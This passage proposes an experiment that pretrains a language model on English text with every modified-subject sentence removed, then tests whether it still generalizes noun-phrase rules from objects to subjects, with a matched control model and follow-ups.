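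The equivalent for language would be to pretrain a large model on text without modified subjects. Researchers would parse the text and delete every sentence in which a prepositional phrase or relative clause modifies a subject. For comparison, they would train a second model of the same size on the original text with an equal number of other sentences of similar length deleted instead. Yamaguchi and colleagues have already removed one kind of grammatical evidence from English text, but they trained only small networks on the result.

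The filter would have to be extremely thorough. Suppose a corpus has 50 billion sentences, one in ten has a modified subject, and the filter misses one in a thousand of these. Five million would remain, about 200 times the number of sentences in the COGS training set. It would be safer to delete anything doubtful, such as every sentence with a preposition or relative pronoun before its main verb, even though this would also remove many harmless sentences.

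The test should use plain English, so that unfamiliar notation cannot cause the errors. For example, both models would choose between "blooming" and "made" after "The flower by the bed is". If the filtered model did about as well as the unfiltered one, it would have extended a rule about noun phrases from objects to subjects without seeing an example. If it did much worse, the success of ordinary large models on such sentences would be due in large part to examples in their training data.

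If the model did poorly, the experiment would need a follow-up, because deleting modified subjects also removes most of the evidence that a subject can be far from its verb. Researchers could put back only subjects with relative clauses, then test the model on subjects with prepositional phrases. They could also add modified subjects back a few at a time. A model that recovered after ten examples would have needed only a little evidence that the rule applies to subjects, while one that needed a million would be learning the construction almost from the beginning.
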